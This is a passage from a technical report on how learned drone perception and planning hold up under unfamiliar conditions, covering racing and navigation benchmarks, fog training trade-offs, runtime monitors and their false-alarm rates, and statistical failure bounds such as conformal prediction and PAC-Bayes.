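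Swift won 15 of its 25 races. It lost four after colliding with its opponent, four after hitting a gate, and two because it was slower. A three-lap race took about 18 seconds, so all 25 races add up to less than eight minutes of flying. Four gate collisions in that time is at least 30 per flight hour. Racing pilots accept risks that a delivery company would not, and the same system would probably crash less often at lower speed. Even so, its wins over champions don't show that it was reliable enough for other work.

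Swift was also tested in a narrow range of conditions, racing indoors on a single 75 m track with seven gates. Kaufmann and colleagues pointed out that its vision system relied on the surroundings looking as they had during training and could fail if they didn't. Human pilots coped much better with changes in lighting. They could also carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not been trained to do.

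In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous racing championship in Abu Dhabi and then beat human champions in a knockout contest. Its system, which the team later described as *MonoRace*, used a single forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, and its network sent commands directly to the motors. The drone reached nearly 100 km/h. Unlike Swift's developers, the team had no motion-capture system at the track, so it corrected the camera settings from recorded flights, using the known shape of the gates.

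That moved autonomous racing from the laboratory to a competition hall, using a drone with simpler sensors. The course was still indoors, with no rain or wind, and the gates were large, distinctive objects that the drone was designed to detect, unlike a new clothesline in a customer's garden.

### Disturbing a learned navigator on purpose

More recent studies change one condition at a time and measure how much a learned navigator's performance drops. *ProtoVis-Nav* (Sui, Hou and Liu, 2026) tested a simulated drone that follows written instructions, such as finding a white truck on an empty street between stone buildings. Its network receives the instruction, the drone's position and two small images, one looking forward and one down, and predicts where to fly next. A flight succeeded if the drone stopped within 20 m of the target.

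| Condition | Successful flights | Average distance from target at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes, no disturbance | 50.8% | 51.8 m |
| Familiar scenes, camera noise | 49.5% | 52.3 m |
| Familiar scenes, position and heading noise | 46.4% | 56.2 m |
| Familiar scenes, inaccurate execution of commands and sideways drift | 47.7% | 59.9 m |
| Maps or objects not used in training, no disturbance | 30.1% | 90.9 m |

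The first four rows each come from 1,410 flights, so each success rate is typically uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points. The small loss from camera noise could therefore be due to chance. Noise in the position and heading reduced success more, probably because a network can average over thousands of noisy pixels but gets only one position at a time.

Performance fell by more than 20 percentage points in unfamiliar surroundings, nearly five times the drop caused by the worst disturbance. This suggests that a noise test on familiar routes is a poor predictor of how a drone will perform in a new town. Some of the unfamiliar routes may have been harder, so unfamiliarity may not account for the whole difference.

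Better systems have not closed this gap. Sui and colleagues list results for three earlier systems on the same two sets of routes.

| System | Success in familiar scenes | Success with new maps or objects | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelUAV (2024) | 16.1% | 11.4% | 29% |
| NavFoM (2025) | 29.2% | 15.6% | 46% |
| LongFly (2025) | 36.4% | 24.2% | 34% |
| ProtoVis-Nav (2026) | 50.8% | 30.1% | 41% |

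The success rate roughly tripled between the first system and the last in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes. But the share of performance lost in unfamiliar scenes shows no downward trend, so most of the progress seems to have come from general improvements in navigation.

The failures also had different causes. In familiar scenes, the drone came within 20 m of the target on 66.5% of flights but stopped there on only 50.8%, so it sometimes failed because it didn't recognise that it had arrived. It collided on 34.4% of flights. According to Sui and colleagues, most failures were collisions, often with trees, branches, poles and wires. Thin objects cover only a few pixels in the network's 256 by 256 images. A lidar or depth camera might help more than further training, because a network can learn very little from a wire one pixel wide.

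The second set of tests leaves out the camera and measures how well a planner performs when it already knows where the obstacles are. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-Aware Flow Planning for Safe UAV Target Following*, trained a network to follow a moving target through simulated forests. The network receives the target's position and a set of points on nearby obstacles, and it generates a flight path. The drone flies the first 0.8 seconds of the path and then plans again. They compared the network with a hand-designed planner that uses the same predictions of the target's movement but calculates a path using fixed rules.

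Success here means that the drone hit nothing and finished within 8 m of the target.

| Conditions | Learned planner | Hand-designed planner |
|---|---|---|
| Forests like those in training | 91% | 58% |
| New obstacle shapes | 100% | 100% |
| New arrangement of obstacles | 92% | 92% |
| New target speeds | 100% | 100% |
| All of these changes together | 50% | 92% |

The learned planner coped well with each change separately but failed half the time when the changes occurred together, which testing one change at a time would have missed. Its main problem in the combined test was falling behind. It finished 6.1 m from the target on average, compared with 4.2 m for the hand-designed planner, but spent slightly less time in collision.

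Unfamiliar conditions can be easier than familiar ones. Both the learned planner and the hand-designed one did better with new obstacle shapes than in the familiar forests, where the hand-designed planner often hit trees. Comparing a planner's performance in familiar and new conditions therefore doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. A fair measure of the harm from distribution shift would compare the learned planner with one trained on the new conditions.

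The success rates in those four rows are also uncertain because they may come from only 12 flights each. The paper reports 50 test flights for each kind of change, but every rate is a multiple of one-twelfth, a pattern 50 flights can't produce. With 12 flights, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 75%, so the learned planner's disadvantage in the combined test is likely but not firmly established.

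Further tests disturbed the planner's inputs. In a forest of medium density, it avoided collisions with delays of up to 0.3 seconds and kept within 8 m of the target more than 93% of the time. When Feng, Zhang and colleagues shifted the target's predicted path by 8 m, the share of time spent tracking the target safely fell by about one percentage point at most. The planner seems robust to moderate errors in its inputs, at least in familiar forests. None of these tests shows how it would perform if a camera failed to detect an obstacle.

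### What the remedies recover, and at what cost

The simplest remedy for bad weather is to include it in the training images. Real fog is hard to schedule and label, so developers usually add it artificially. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did the same with darkness, training their detectors further on images with milder levels of simulated low light. At the darkest level, which they kept out of the training, recall (the share of people detected) rose from zero to between 0.06 and 0.19. The detectors also lost some accuracy in other conditions, with the loss varying by design, and the improvement did not carry over to real night images.

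The last result matters most, because a detector can learn patterns in simulated images as easily as those of real darkness. *HazyDet* addresses this problem by training the detector first on thousands of images with synthetic haze, then on 400 with real haze. The second stage keeps the network's early and middle layers fixed and changes the rest slowly, so that the detector doesn't simply memorise the few real images. This method still requires some images of real fog from places like those where the drone will fly.

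Training on fog can reduce accuracy in clear weather. The clearest measurements of this come from cameras on the ground that look for drones in the sky. They illustrate the trade-off but aren't evidence of how well a drone's own camera works, since a small dark object against the sky is a very different target from a person on grass. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained one detector on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and artificially foggy ones. The table gives their average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

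| Test images | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Lightest fog | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| Moderate fog | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| Heaviest fog | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The mixed training lowered performance by 0.052 in clear weather, or about 9%, and raised it by 0.320 in moderate fog. By this measure, it is better overall if more than about 14% of the images are moderately foggy. If all the fog were the heaviest kind, more than 42% of the images would have to be foggy, because neither detector works well in those conditions. A delivery company that doesn't fly in fog would be better off with the clear-weather detector, if it can reliably keep its drones on the ground when fog forms.

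Adding bad-weather images to the training data doesn't always make detectors worse in clear weather. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) also worked with ground cameras that look for drones. They added computer-generated images of rain, fog, snow and different seasons to a large existing training set, and these made up about 28% of the total. On a collection of real images without visible rain, snow or fog, the share of drones that seven detectors missed fell from 9.8% to 5.4% on average, but false alarms rose from 2.6% to 4.6% of all detections. On a second real collection, the detectors' precision score rose by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and on a third it hardly changed.

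Part of that gain may have come simply from having more images. When Lenhard and colleagues replaced existing images with weather images and kept the total the same, they found no consistent benefit on the public collections. Developers therefore seem to do best by adding weather images to a varied training set instead of giving up other kinds of variety for them, though this takes more computing and more work on the simulator.

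Software can also remove the fog from an image before the detector processes it. The restored image may look better to a person, but the software can blur fine details or introduce false ones. Both *HazyDet* and the fog study by Levy Birkental and colleagues cite earlier work in which such artefacts reduced a detector's accuracy. Small objects are affected most, and almost all objects appear small in images taken from a drone.

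*Sensor fusion* combines different kinds of sensor so that one can compensate for another, but conditions such as fog can degrade several at once. Levy Birkental and colleagues describe an earlier test in which simulated fog greatly reduced the accuracy of a car's detector that combined a camera with lidar, because fog affects both sensors. Training on mixed weather recovered about 63% of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy in clear conditions by about 8%. Radar would complement a camera better than lidar in fog, but it adds weight, uses power and, as in the ball-dodging tests, locates objects less precisely.

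Software can also correct a learned planner's output. In the flow planner for following a target, an extra step checks the first part of each path and moves any point too close to an obstacle farther away. This step cut the share of time the drone spent in collision from 14% to zero in familiar forests and from 5.7% to 0.2% in the altered ones. It also made the drone follow its target less closely, at an average of 4.4 m instead of 3.5 m in the familiar forests, and increased the time needed to calculate each new plan from 0.18 to 0.30 seconds. The correction depends on knowing where the obstacles are, so it would not protect a drone from a wire that its sensors had missed.

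*Adaptation in flight* adjusts the drone's software to the conditions it meets while it flies, and suits physical disturbances such as wind. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, the accelerometers measure a different force from the one the flight controller predicted, and the controller can estimate the wind from the difference and compensate. Neural-Fly (2022) learned from 12 minutes of flight data and then adapted to winds of up to 12 m/s in a wind tunnel. Because these systems change their own behaviour in the air, engineers also have to show that no sequence of gusts or faulty readings can make them unstable.

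Object recognition is much harder to adapt this way, because the drone has no correct answers to check its output against. One common approach uses two copies of a detector. A "teacher" labels new foggy images, and a "student" learns from the teacher's most confident labels. If the teacher misses a person in the fog, the student learns to treat that person as background.

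## Can a drone tell that its own perception is failing?

A detector that misses a person in fog produces the same output as it would for an empty field. To catch such failures in flight, engineers can add a *runtime monitor*, software that checks whether the drone can trust another component's output. Because the monitor has no correct answer to compare with, it relies on indirect signs of trouble, such as low confidence or an image unlike the training data, and raises an alarm when one of them crosses a threshold.

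### Signs that an output may be wrong

The network's own *confidence* costs almost nothing to check. A classifier calculates a raw score l for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

p_c = e^(l_c) / Σ e^(l_k)

Suppose a network that can label objects only as aeroplanes, helicopters or birds gives an object raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these scores into shares that sum to 100%. The aeroplane has the largest share, so the network labels the object an aeroplane with 94% confidence. A monitor can raise an alarm when the largest share is low or when the entropy, H = −Σ p_c·log p_c, is high, where p_c is the share of class c. Entropy is zero when one class has the whole share and highest when all classes have equal shares.

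Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the network is right. About 80% of the objects labelled with 80% confidence, for example, should have the correct label. Developers can improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a number T. With T = 2, the confidence in the example drops from 94% to 74%, but "aeroplane" still has the highest score.

Developers have to choose T using images they already have. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, warn that networks are often confidently wrong on out-of-distribution inputs and that calibration is hard to preserve under distribution shift. If the object in the example were a balloon, which isn't one of the network's classes, the network would still divide shares adding up to 1 among the classes it knows.

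*Disagreement among several networks* is another sign of failing perception. Developers might train five networks from different random starting points and run all of them on each image. If their scores for a person on a lawn are 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.33, which is a good reason for doubt. But five networks need about five times the computing, and they can make the same mistakes because they learn from the same images. In the simulated dusk described earlier, all three detectors found nobody, so comparing them would not have revealed the failure.

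A monitor can also measure *distance from the training data*. Just before it assigns a label, a network summarises the object as a list of numbers called features, z. Developers record the average μ and covariance Σ of these features for each class in the training data. The monitor then calculates how far a new object is from each class:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

With a single feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² is the squared difference from the class mean divided by the variance, the same calculation as in the Kalman filter's innovation test. If aeroplanes average 2.0 on a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5, an object with a value of 4.0 is four standard deviations from the mean, so D² is 16. The method works only if the network produces unusual feature values for unfamiliar objects. A network trained to separate aeroplanes from helicopters may not extract the features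 that distinguish a drone from both.

A drone can check whether its predictions from successive frames contradict each other without access to the network's features. *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems* (Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that uses its camera to line up with a ground vehicle. The software acts fully on a predicted heading only if the vehicle looks large enough in the image and the last few predictions agree. Checking for agreement can catch an output that flickers, but not an error that repeats in every frame, such as a detector missing the same person each time.

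Comparing different sensors can reveal a steady error. If radar tracks something 30 m ahead but the camera's detector finds nothing there, one of them is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, and a single cause could make both fail.

### Spotting an aircraft that wasn't in the training data

*Open-set detection* recognises known kinds of object and marks anything else as unknown. It matters for detect and avoid because no training set contains every balloon, bird and drone design that a drone could meet.

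In *Model-Agnostic Open-Set Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection for Reliable UAV Perception*, Loukovitis, Arsenos and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on aeroplanes and helicopters and kept drones out of the training data to serve as the unknown class. They used a dataset that Amazon Prime Air released for a competition in 2021, which contains about 164 hours of flight and 3.3 million labelled images. Their monitor accepts an object as known only if the softmax confidence is high enough and the object's features clearly match one known class.

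*AUROC* is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen known object as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The combined test reached 0.982 on the Amazon images. On images from real flights in different conditions, it reached 0.874, so it scored the unknown object as more familiar in about one pair in eight. A standard YOLOv5 detector reached 0.789 on the same flights.

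The paper describes these as flight tests, but the images came from a 2024 study of detector robustness. The researchers ran the monitor on recorded images, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would have helped a drone avoid anything. The monitor slowed processing only slightly, from 24.07 to 23.96 frames a second. They measured this on an A10G, a data-centre graphics card, although they also claim real-time performance on small onboard computers.

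A detector that flags unknown objects also needs to separate them from background, such as a patch of cloud. *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection* (Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos, 2025) describes a small extra network that sorts detections into known objects, unknown objects and background. The network combines confidence, entropy and feature-space scores, and takes less than two minutes to train on an ordinary processor.

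| Method, tested on real flight images | AUROC, known against unknown |
|---|---|
| Standard YOLOv5 detector | 0.789 |
| Softmax entropy alone | 0.798 |
| Confidence and feature-space test together | 0.874 |
| Small network that combines all the scores | 0.897 |
| Same network, trained without unknown objects from these flights | 0.823–0.867 |

The last row matters most for a new operating area. The small network needed examples of unknown objects from the same set of flights to reach 0.897, so such objects were less unfamiliar to it. It did worse than the earlier paper's simpler test when the researchers substituted ordinary photographs, another drone collection or artificial features for those examples.

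The type of confusion also matters for avoiding collisions. A drone should keep clear of both a helicopter and an unfamiliar aircraft, so confusing them does less harm than treating either one as background. With ordinary photographs as the substitute, the AUROC was only 0.722 for separating known from unknown objects, but 0.951 for the more important task of separating unknown objects from background.

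Both methods can assess only the boxes that the detector draws, so they cannot flag an aircraft that it misses. Missed objects were the main failure in the degraded search-and-rescue images, so open-set detection leaves a large part of the problem unsolved.

### Why almost every alarm would be false

When bad frames are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. If 1 frame in 10,000 is bad, a million frames include 100 bad ones. A monitor that catches 95% of bad frames and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would catch 95 of those 100, but it would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 good frames. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms would be right, or about 1 in 106.

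At 30 frames a second, the monitor raises about 18 false alarms a minute, while a bad frame occurs only about once every five and a half minutes. If the drone abandoned its delivery at every alarm, it would hardly ever complete one. The Watchkeeper crews disabled automatic aborts that they expected to trigger unnecessarily, and delivery drone operators would probably do the same.

The general formula is

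share of alarms that are right = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

where b is the share of frames that are bad, r is the share of bad frames caught and f is the share of good frames wrongly flagged. For half the alarms to be right in this example, f would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.01%. AUROC gives no hint of this problem because it doesn't depend on b.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested freely available monitoring software on aerial photographs. They trained networks to label scene types, then tested them on the same types from a different image collection. One network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Six methods that judge one image at a time used that network's outputs to detect the unfamiliar images, with AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. When set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, they also flagged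 83–88% of the familiar ones. At that rate, a camera taking 30 frames a second of familiar scenes would trigger roughly 1,500 false alarms a minute.

### Pooling frames, and the delay it adds

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. If each good frame has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm would then occur about once every nine hours instead of 18 times a minute. The monitor would miss isolated bad frames, but these are usually harmless.

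However, successive frames aren't independent, because glare usually lasts for more than one. Suppose that a wrongly flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 18 wrongly flagged frames a minute would then come in about 1.8 runs, 81% of which would last at least three frames. Requiring three in a row would still leave about 1.5 false alarms a minute. To estimate how much pooling frames helps, developers need to measure how long false alarms last as well as how often they occur.

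Another approach compares a window of recent images with the training data to detect a shift between them. A slight change in brightness may mean nothing in one image but be clear in the average of 64. Almansour and Tonguz tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection rates generally rose with window size, but they also depended on the test used. One test had a consistently high detection rate with only 16 images, while another rarely detected the shift in small windows.

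The published processing times don't include the time needed to fill the window with images, which depends on the camera. The single-image methods took 0.1 to 3.7 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. If processing a window takes about as long, the wait for images will probably matter far more. The table shows this wait for a drone flying at 15 m/s with a 30-frame-a-second camera.

| Images in the window | Time to collect them | Distance flown |
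|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.53 s | 8 m |
| 32 | 1.07 s | 16 m |
| 64 | 2.13 s | 32 m |

These may be underestimates, because 64 frames from two seconds of video are nearly identical and contain much less information than 64 separate photographs. A drone might have to sample one frame a second for a minute to get a similar benefit. This is fast enough to notice nightfall or an unfamiliar landscape, but too slow to warn of a missed wire.

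The delay also lowers the drone's safe speed if the drone has to wait for the monitor before braking. In the earlier example of an obstacle first detected at 20 m, adding a one-second monitoring window reduces the top safe speed from 12.7 to about 9.1 m/s.

### Looking for trouble in the drone's movements

A monitor can also track the drone's flight behavior instead of its camera images. If the planner keeps switching between passing a tree on the left and on the right, its commands become erratic, and the monitor may detect this before the drone gets dangerously close to the tree.

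*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 5,000 simulated PX4 flights designed to challenge obstacle avoidance. Up to 89% of unsafe states came with erratic decisions, and up to 74% of erratic decisions led to unsafe states. The paper's monitor uses an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal signals. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that something is wrong.

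The monitor detected erratic behaviour with up to 96% precision (the share of alarms that were right) and 93% recall (the share of actual cases it caught). Predicting unsafe flight was harder, with up to 74% precision and 87% recall. The longest warning time was 50 seconds.

Precision would be lower on routine deliveries, because the simulations contained far more danger than ordinary flights do. If half the test cases were unsafe, a monitor with 74% precision and 87% recall would have wrongly flagged about 31% of the safe ones. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 1 alarm in 350 would be right if 1 case in 1,000 were unsafe in service. The true proportions of unsafe cases may differ from these examples.

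Mechanical damage can show up in the rotor speeds before the drone loses control. van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, a study from Delft University of Technology published in PNAS, used an effect called *critical slowing down*. As a system gets closer to instability, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A simple model is

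x_t = φ·x_(t−1) + noise

where x_t is the current deviation from normal and φ is the fraction left over from the previous sample. If φ is 0.5, half of a disturbance remains after one sample. If φ is 0.95, it takes about 14 samples to halve. At 1, the drone no longer recovers. The monitor estimates φ by calculating how strongly each rotor's speed correlates with its own value one sample earlier, over a window of 0.6 seconds.

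In 247 autonomous flights, the researchers compared undamaged drones with drones that had 10% or 15% cut off one blade tip. The correlation rose with the damage. A typical value from a flight with 10% damage was higher than one from an undamaged flight 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With 15% damage, it was higher 76% of the time. At that level the drone sometimes lost control during demanding manoeuvres, and at about 30% it could no longer fly stably.

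This signal is modest for raising an alarm on a single flight, but it could help a maintenance crew compare many flights. Wind also raised the correlation, so moderate damage was hard to distinguish from gusts. The method doesn't measure how close the drone is to losing control. The researchers calculated the values after the flights, and all 247 flights ended without a crash, so the results show how the correlation changed with damage but not how often an alarm would have prevented an accident.

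*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, turned the signal into a forecast. The software looks for warning signs over several time windows, which last 0.4, 1 and 1.5 seconds on the smallest drone. When the shorter windows trigger alarms one after another, the software estimates how soon the longest will trigger one. The researchers made drones lose control by spinning them very fast.

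Compared with earlier neural networks, the method cut alarms before the dangerous manoeuvre by at least 83%, but it gave less warning of loss of control, about 0.44 seconds on average and 0.9 seconds at most. van Beers and colleagues consider this enough for a corrective action, since the flight controller runs thousands of times a second. It would leave little time to spare for an emergency landing, which took about 0.35 seconds to start in the PX4 tests by Parmar and colleagues.

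On another drone, the method detected all 34 losses of control but also raised false alarms on 2 of 11 normal flights. A delivery company could not accept that rate, though it might be lower for delivery drones because these normal flights included aggressive manoeuvres.

Monitors of this kind check whether the controller can keep the aircraft stable. They don't check whether the cameras have detected what is ahead, so a drone can fly steadily into a wire without triggering them.

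### Unfamiliar doesn't mean wrong

Many studies test a monitor by mixing familiar and unfamiliar images and counting how many it sorts correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) object in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this measures the wrong thing, because a network can label an unfamiliar image correctly and mislabel a familiar one. If the monitor rejects a correct label, the drone becomes less useful, while accepting a wrong one may be dangerous.

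In one example, a network classified small photographs of animals and vehicles. It labelled 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% after one increase in brightness and 55.2% after a further increase. These figures don't establish how bright an image must be to count as unfamiliar.

Suppose the network labels 1,000 original images and 1,000 at the lower of these added brightness levels, and a monitor flags every brightened image and none of the originals. The monitor gets a perfect score on the usual test, but it rejects 804 correct labels along with 196 wrong ones and accepts all 63 wrong labels on the original images, about a quarter of the total errors.

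Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 54 combinations of images and networks. They found that good results at spotting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results didn't identify the one that caught errors best. They therefore recommend judging a monitor by how well it rejects a network's wrong outputs and keeps its correct ones. The same problem arises with the aerial photographs, because the network still labelled 84% of the new collection correctly. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would therefore raise mostly unnecessary alarms.

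The open-set studies avoid half of this problem. A detector trained only on aeroplanes and helicopters can't label a drone correctly, so rejecting the label it gives a drone never discards a right answer. But Loukovitis and colleagues' three-way study counts a helicopter labelled as an aeroplane as a known object, so a monitor can score well while accepting the wrong label.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can still be useful, because developers can only count errors on images for which they have the right answers, and they have none for conditions they didn't foresee. Hodge and colleagues treat out-of-distribution detection as a way to notice that a drone has left its operational design domain. An alarm can be useful even when the network's latest answer is right, because nobody has measured how often it will be right in those conditions. Developers need to test how reliably such a monitor recognises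 the limits of the domain, separately from counting wrong labels.

Sinha and colleagues propose judging a monitor by whether it uses information from the whole system to detect poor performance before a failure occurs. They argue that even correct labels aren't the final goal, because the detector is only one part of the drone. A drone that mistakes a parked van for a lorry still flies around it, but missing a person under the delivery point for two seconds is a serious error, even though those 60 frames may be a tiny share of the flight.

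On this view, a test should count how many dangerous events the monitor catches early enough for the drone to respond, and how many false alarms it raises per flight hour. Whether a warning comes early enough depends on the phase of flight. Amazon's MK30 descends to the drop point at an average of about 1.4 m/s, so it moves little more than a metre during a one-second monitoring window. At cruising speed, it travels 30 m in the same time.

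## What failure rates can be guaranteed mathematically?

Researchers use three families of mathematical methods to set an upper limit on how often a system will fail on future flights, which a runtime monitor's test results don't provide. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors to bound the next one. *PAC-Bayes bounds* give an upper limit on a learned policy's average failure rate in places where it hasn't flown. *Formal verification* and *reachability analysis* prove that a network's output or a drone's path stays within fixed limits for every input in a stated range.

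The guarantees demonstrated on drones so far are weak. Those derived from data typically allow failure in 10–20% of cases. Formal proofs rule out failure only while the sensing error stays within an assumed limit.

### Bounding the next error with past ones

Suppose a drone's camera sometimes overestimates the distance to an obstacle, and engineers want to know how much extra clearance the planner should leave. They measure the overestimate in n test scenes, choose an acceptable risk α and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The bound is the error at position

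k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 past errors and a 5% risk, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the bound is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 m, the planner keeps an extra 0.8 m away from every obstacle. The next overestimate will be 0.8 m or less with a probability of at least 95%.

The proof relies on ranking the new error together with the 199 old ones, from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the new scene from the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The error stays within the bound if its rank is 190 or lower, which has a probability of 190/200.

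This works for any detector and any distribution of errors, although a bad detector gets a wide bound. The proof requires *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the 200 errors is equally likely. If 199 scenes come from July and the new one comes from a snowstorm in December, the errors aren't exchangeable and the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

Even when the errors are exchangeable, the 95% is an average over all conditions. Suppose 80% of the scenes are in daylight, where the bound holds 99% of the time, and 20% are at dusk, where it holds 79% of the time. The overall figure is 95%, but if a drone flies only at dusk, its errors exceed the bound 21% of the time, about four times the 5% its operator expects.

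The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of test scenes that the engineers might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) shows with a simple simulated problem that many individual predictors miss the promised rate even though their average meets it. When a bound is computed from 199 past errors, the share of new errors it covers is typically within about 1.5 percentage points of 95%, but is below 95% nearly half the time.

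### How much data a small risk requires

The bound has to be one of the past errors, so k can't be larger than n. This sets a minimum for the amount of data:

n ≥ 1/α − 1

With 199 observed errors, the smallest risk that engineers can guarantee is 1 in 200, and the bound is then the largest of those errors. Guaranteeing a risk of 10⁻⁶ requires at least 999,999 observed errors.

A drone also makes many predictions in one flight. Suppose it makes one a second for ten minutes, or 600 in all, and engineers accept a 5% risk that any prediction's error exceeds the error bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*), so limiting the risk for each prediction to 0.05/600, or 1 in 12,000, keeps the total risk within 5%. Guaranteeing that limit requires at least 11,999 past errors. With exactly that many, the error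 bound equals the largest of them, so a single outlier can determine the clearance for every flight.

The union bound is pessimistic because bad predictions, like a monitor's false alarms, tend to come in runs. If the same fog causes 100 bad predictions, the bound counts the risk of each one separately.

Calibrating on whole flights is usually better. Engineers record only the largest error from each of 199 flights and use the 190th smallest of these as the bound. The largest error on a new flight then has at least a 95% probability of staying within the bound, in which case the errors of all 600 predictions on that flight do too. Exchangeability is also more plausible for whole flights, because one flight can be a fair substitute for another even if the errors within each flight are alike.

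The drawback is that each flight now counts as one data point, however many images the drone took. Guaranteeing a risk of one in a million per flight would take 999,999 calibration flights, or about 167,000 hours at ten minutes each. Even if Amazon had measured the largest error on each of the 6,300 test flights it reports for the MK30, those flights could guarantee a risk of about 1 in 6,300 per flight at best.

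### Conformal prediction on drones

Most drone results with conformal prediction come from simulators. Kim and Kim (2026) used it in *SCORE* to draw a region around each obstacle for the planner to avoid. They calibrated its size so that the region should contain the true obstacle about 90% of the time, then simulated flights through a scanned cave in fog. They tested three region shapes at about the same coverage, with 50 flights each.

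| Shape of the region | Flights that reached the goal safely | Flights that touched a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the obstacle's surface | 49 | 0 |
| Convex hull (the tightest shape with no inward curves) | 35 | 14 |
| Box | 27 | 2 |

All three shapes had the same guarantee but gave very different results. A box around a curved cave wall also covers much of the open passage, so the planner often found no way through. With the convex hull, the planner's software sometimes failed at a narrow exit and produced an impossible path. A guarantee about perception errors therefore doesn't limit the crash rate unless the planner can still find a route around the enlarged obstacles.

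The method also can't guarantee anything about an obstacle that no sensor detects, because it has no measured distance to correct. In Kim and Kim's simulation, the software could use a lidar and a thermal camera together to certify 62% of the space near obstacles in clear air, but only 37% when visibility fell to 8 m. A wire too thin for any of a drone's sensors to detect would be in the uncertified space.

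In *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*, Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) bounded the error in software's estimate of a simulated aircraft's position relative to a refuelling basket. The software made this estimate from a camera, satellite positioning and flight instruments. They calibrated the bound on 481 samples and checked it on a separate flight, where 716 of 790 errors (about 91%) fell within it. Because those errors all came from one flight, they are closer to one test than to 790. With a controller that allowed for both this error and the aircraft's uncertain motion, the aircraft passed close to the centre of the basket on 45 of 50 approaches, compared with 34 with a controller that allowed for neither.

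Tests in real flight are rarer. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes 30 flights by a quadcopter whose planner used a conformal warning score with a cut-off set for a 5% error rate. The planner stayed below the cut-off in simulation, but the real drone occasionally exceeded it, perhaps because of errors in the state estimate or low-level flight control that the simulator left out.

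*Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) applied a related statistical guarantee to a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, which flew among obstacles for 7.5 seconds. The accepted risk of failure was 10% per flight. A drone that failed that often would fail 48 times per flight hour. Even for this modest guarantee, collecting the disturbance data through repeated flights is impractical, according to the paper.

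### Bounding how often a learned policy fails

Conformal prediction bounds the size of an error. A PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bound limits the average loss of a learned policy, where the loss might be 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe flight.

Engineers generate N training environments at random, such as simulated obstacle courses. Before using them, they choose a starting distribution of policies, P₀. Training on the courses produces a new distribution, P, and the drone picks a policy from it at random. If C is the average cost on the training courses, the average cost on new courses is at most

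C + √R, where R = [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N)

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the policies from where they started. Policies that have changed a lot may be overfitted to the training courses, so they get a larger penalty. The number δ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong because the training courses happened to be unrepresentative. The guarantee applies only to new courses drawn from the same distribution as the training ones.

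Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, applied this to a simulated quadrotor that used depth images to fly through a tunnel full of cylinders. At each step, its network chose one of 25 short manoeuvres. They set δ to 1% and measured the true cost on 5,000 new courses.

| Training courses | Guaranteed average cost | Measured average cost |
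|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.0% | 18.3% |
| 2,000 | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| 4,000 | 21.6% | 18.4% |

The bound is fairly close to the measured value. Using four times as many courses brought it closer but didn't improve the policy.

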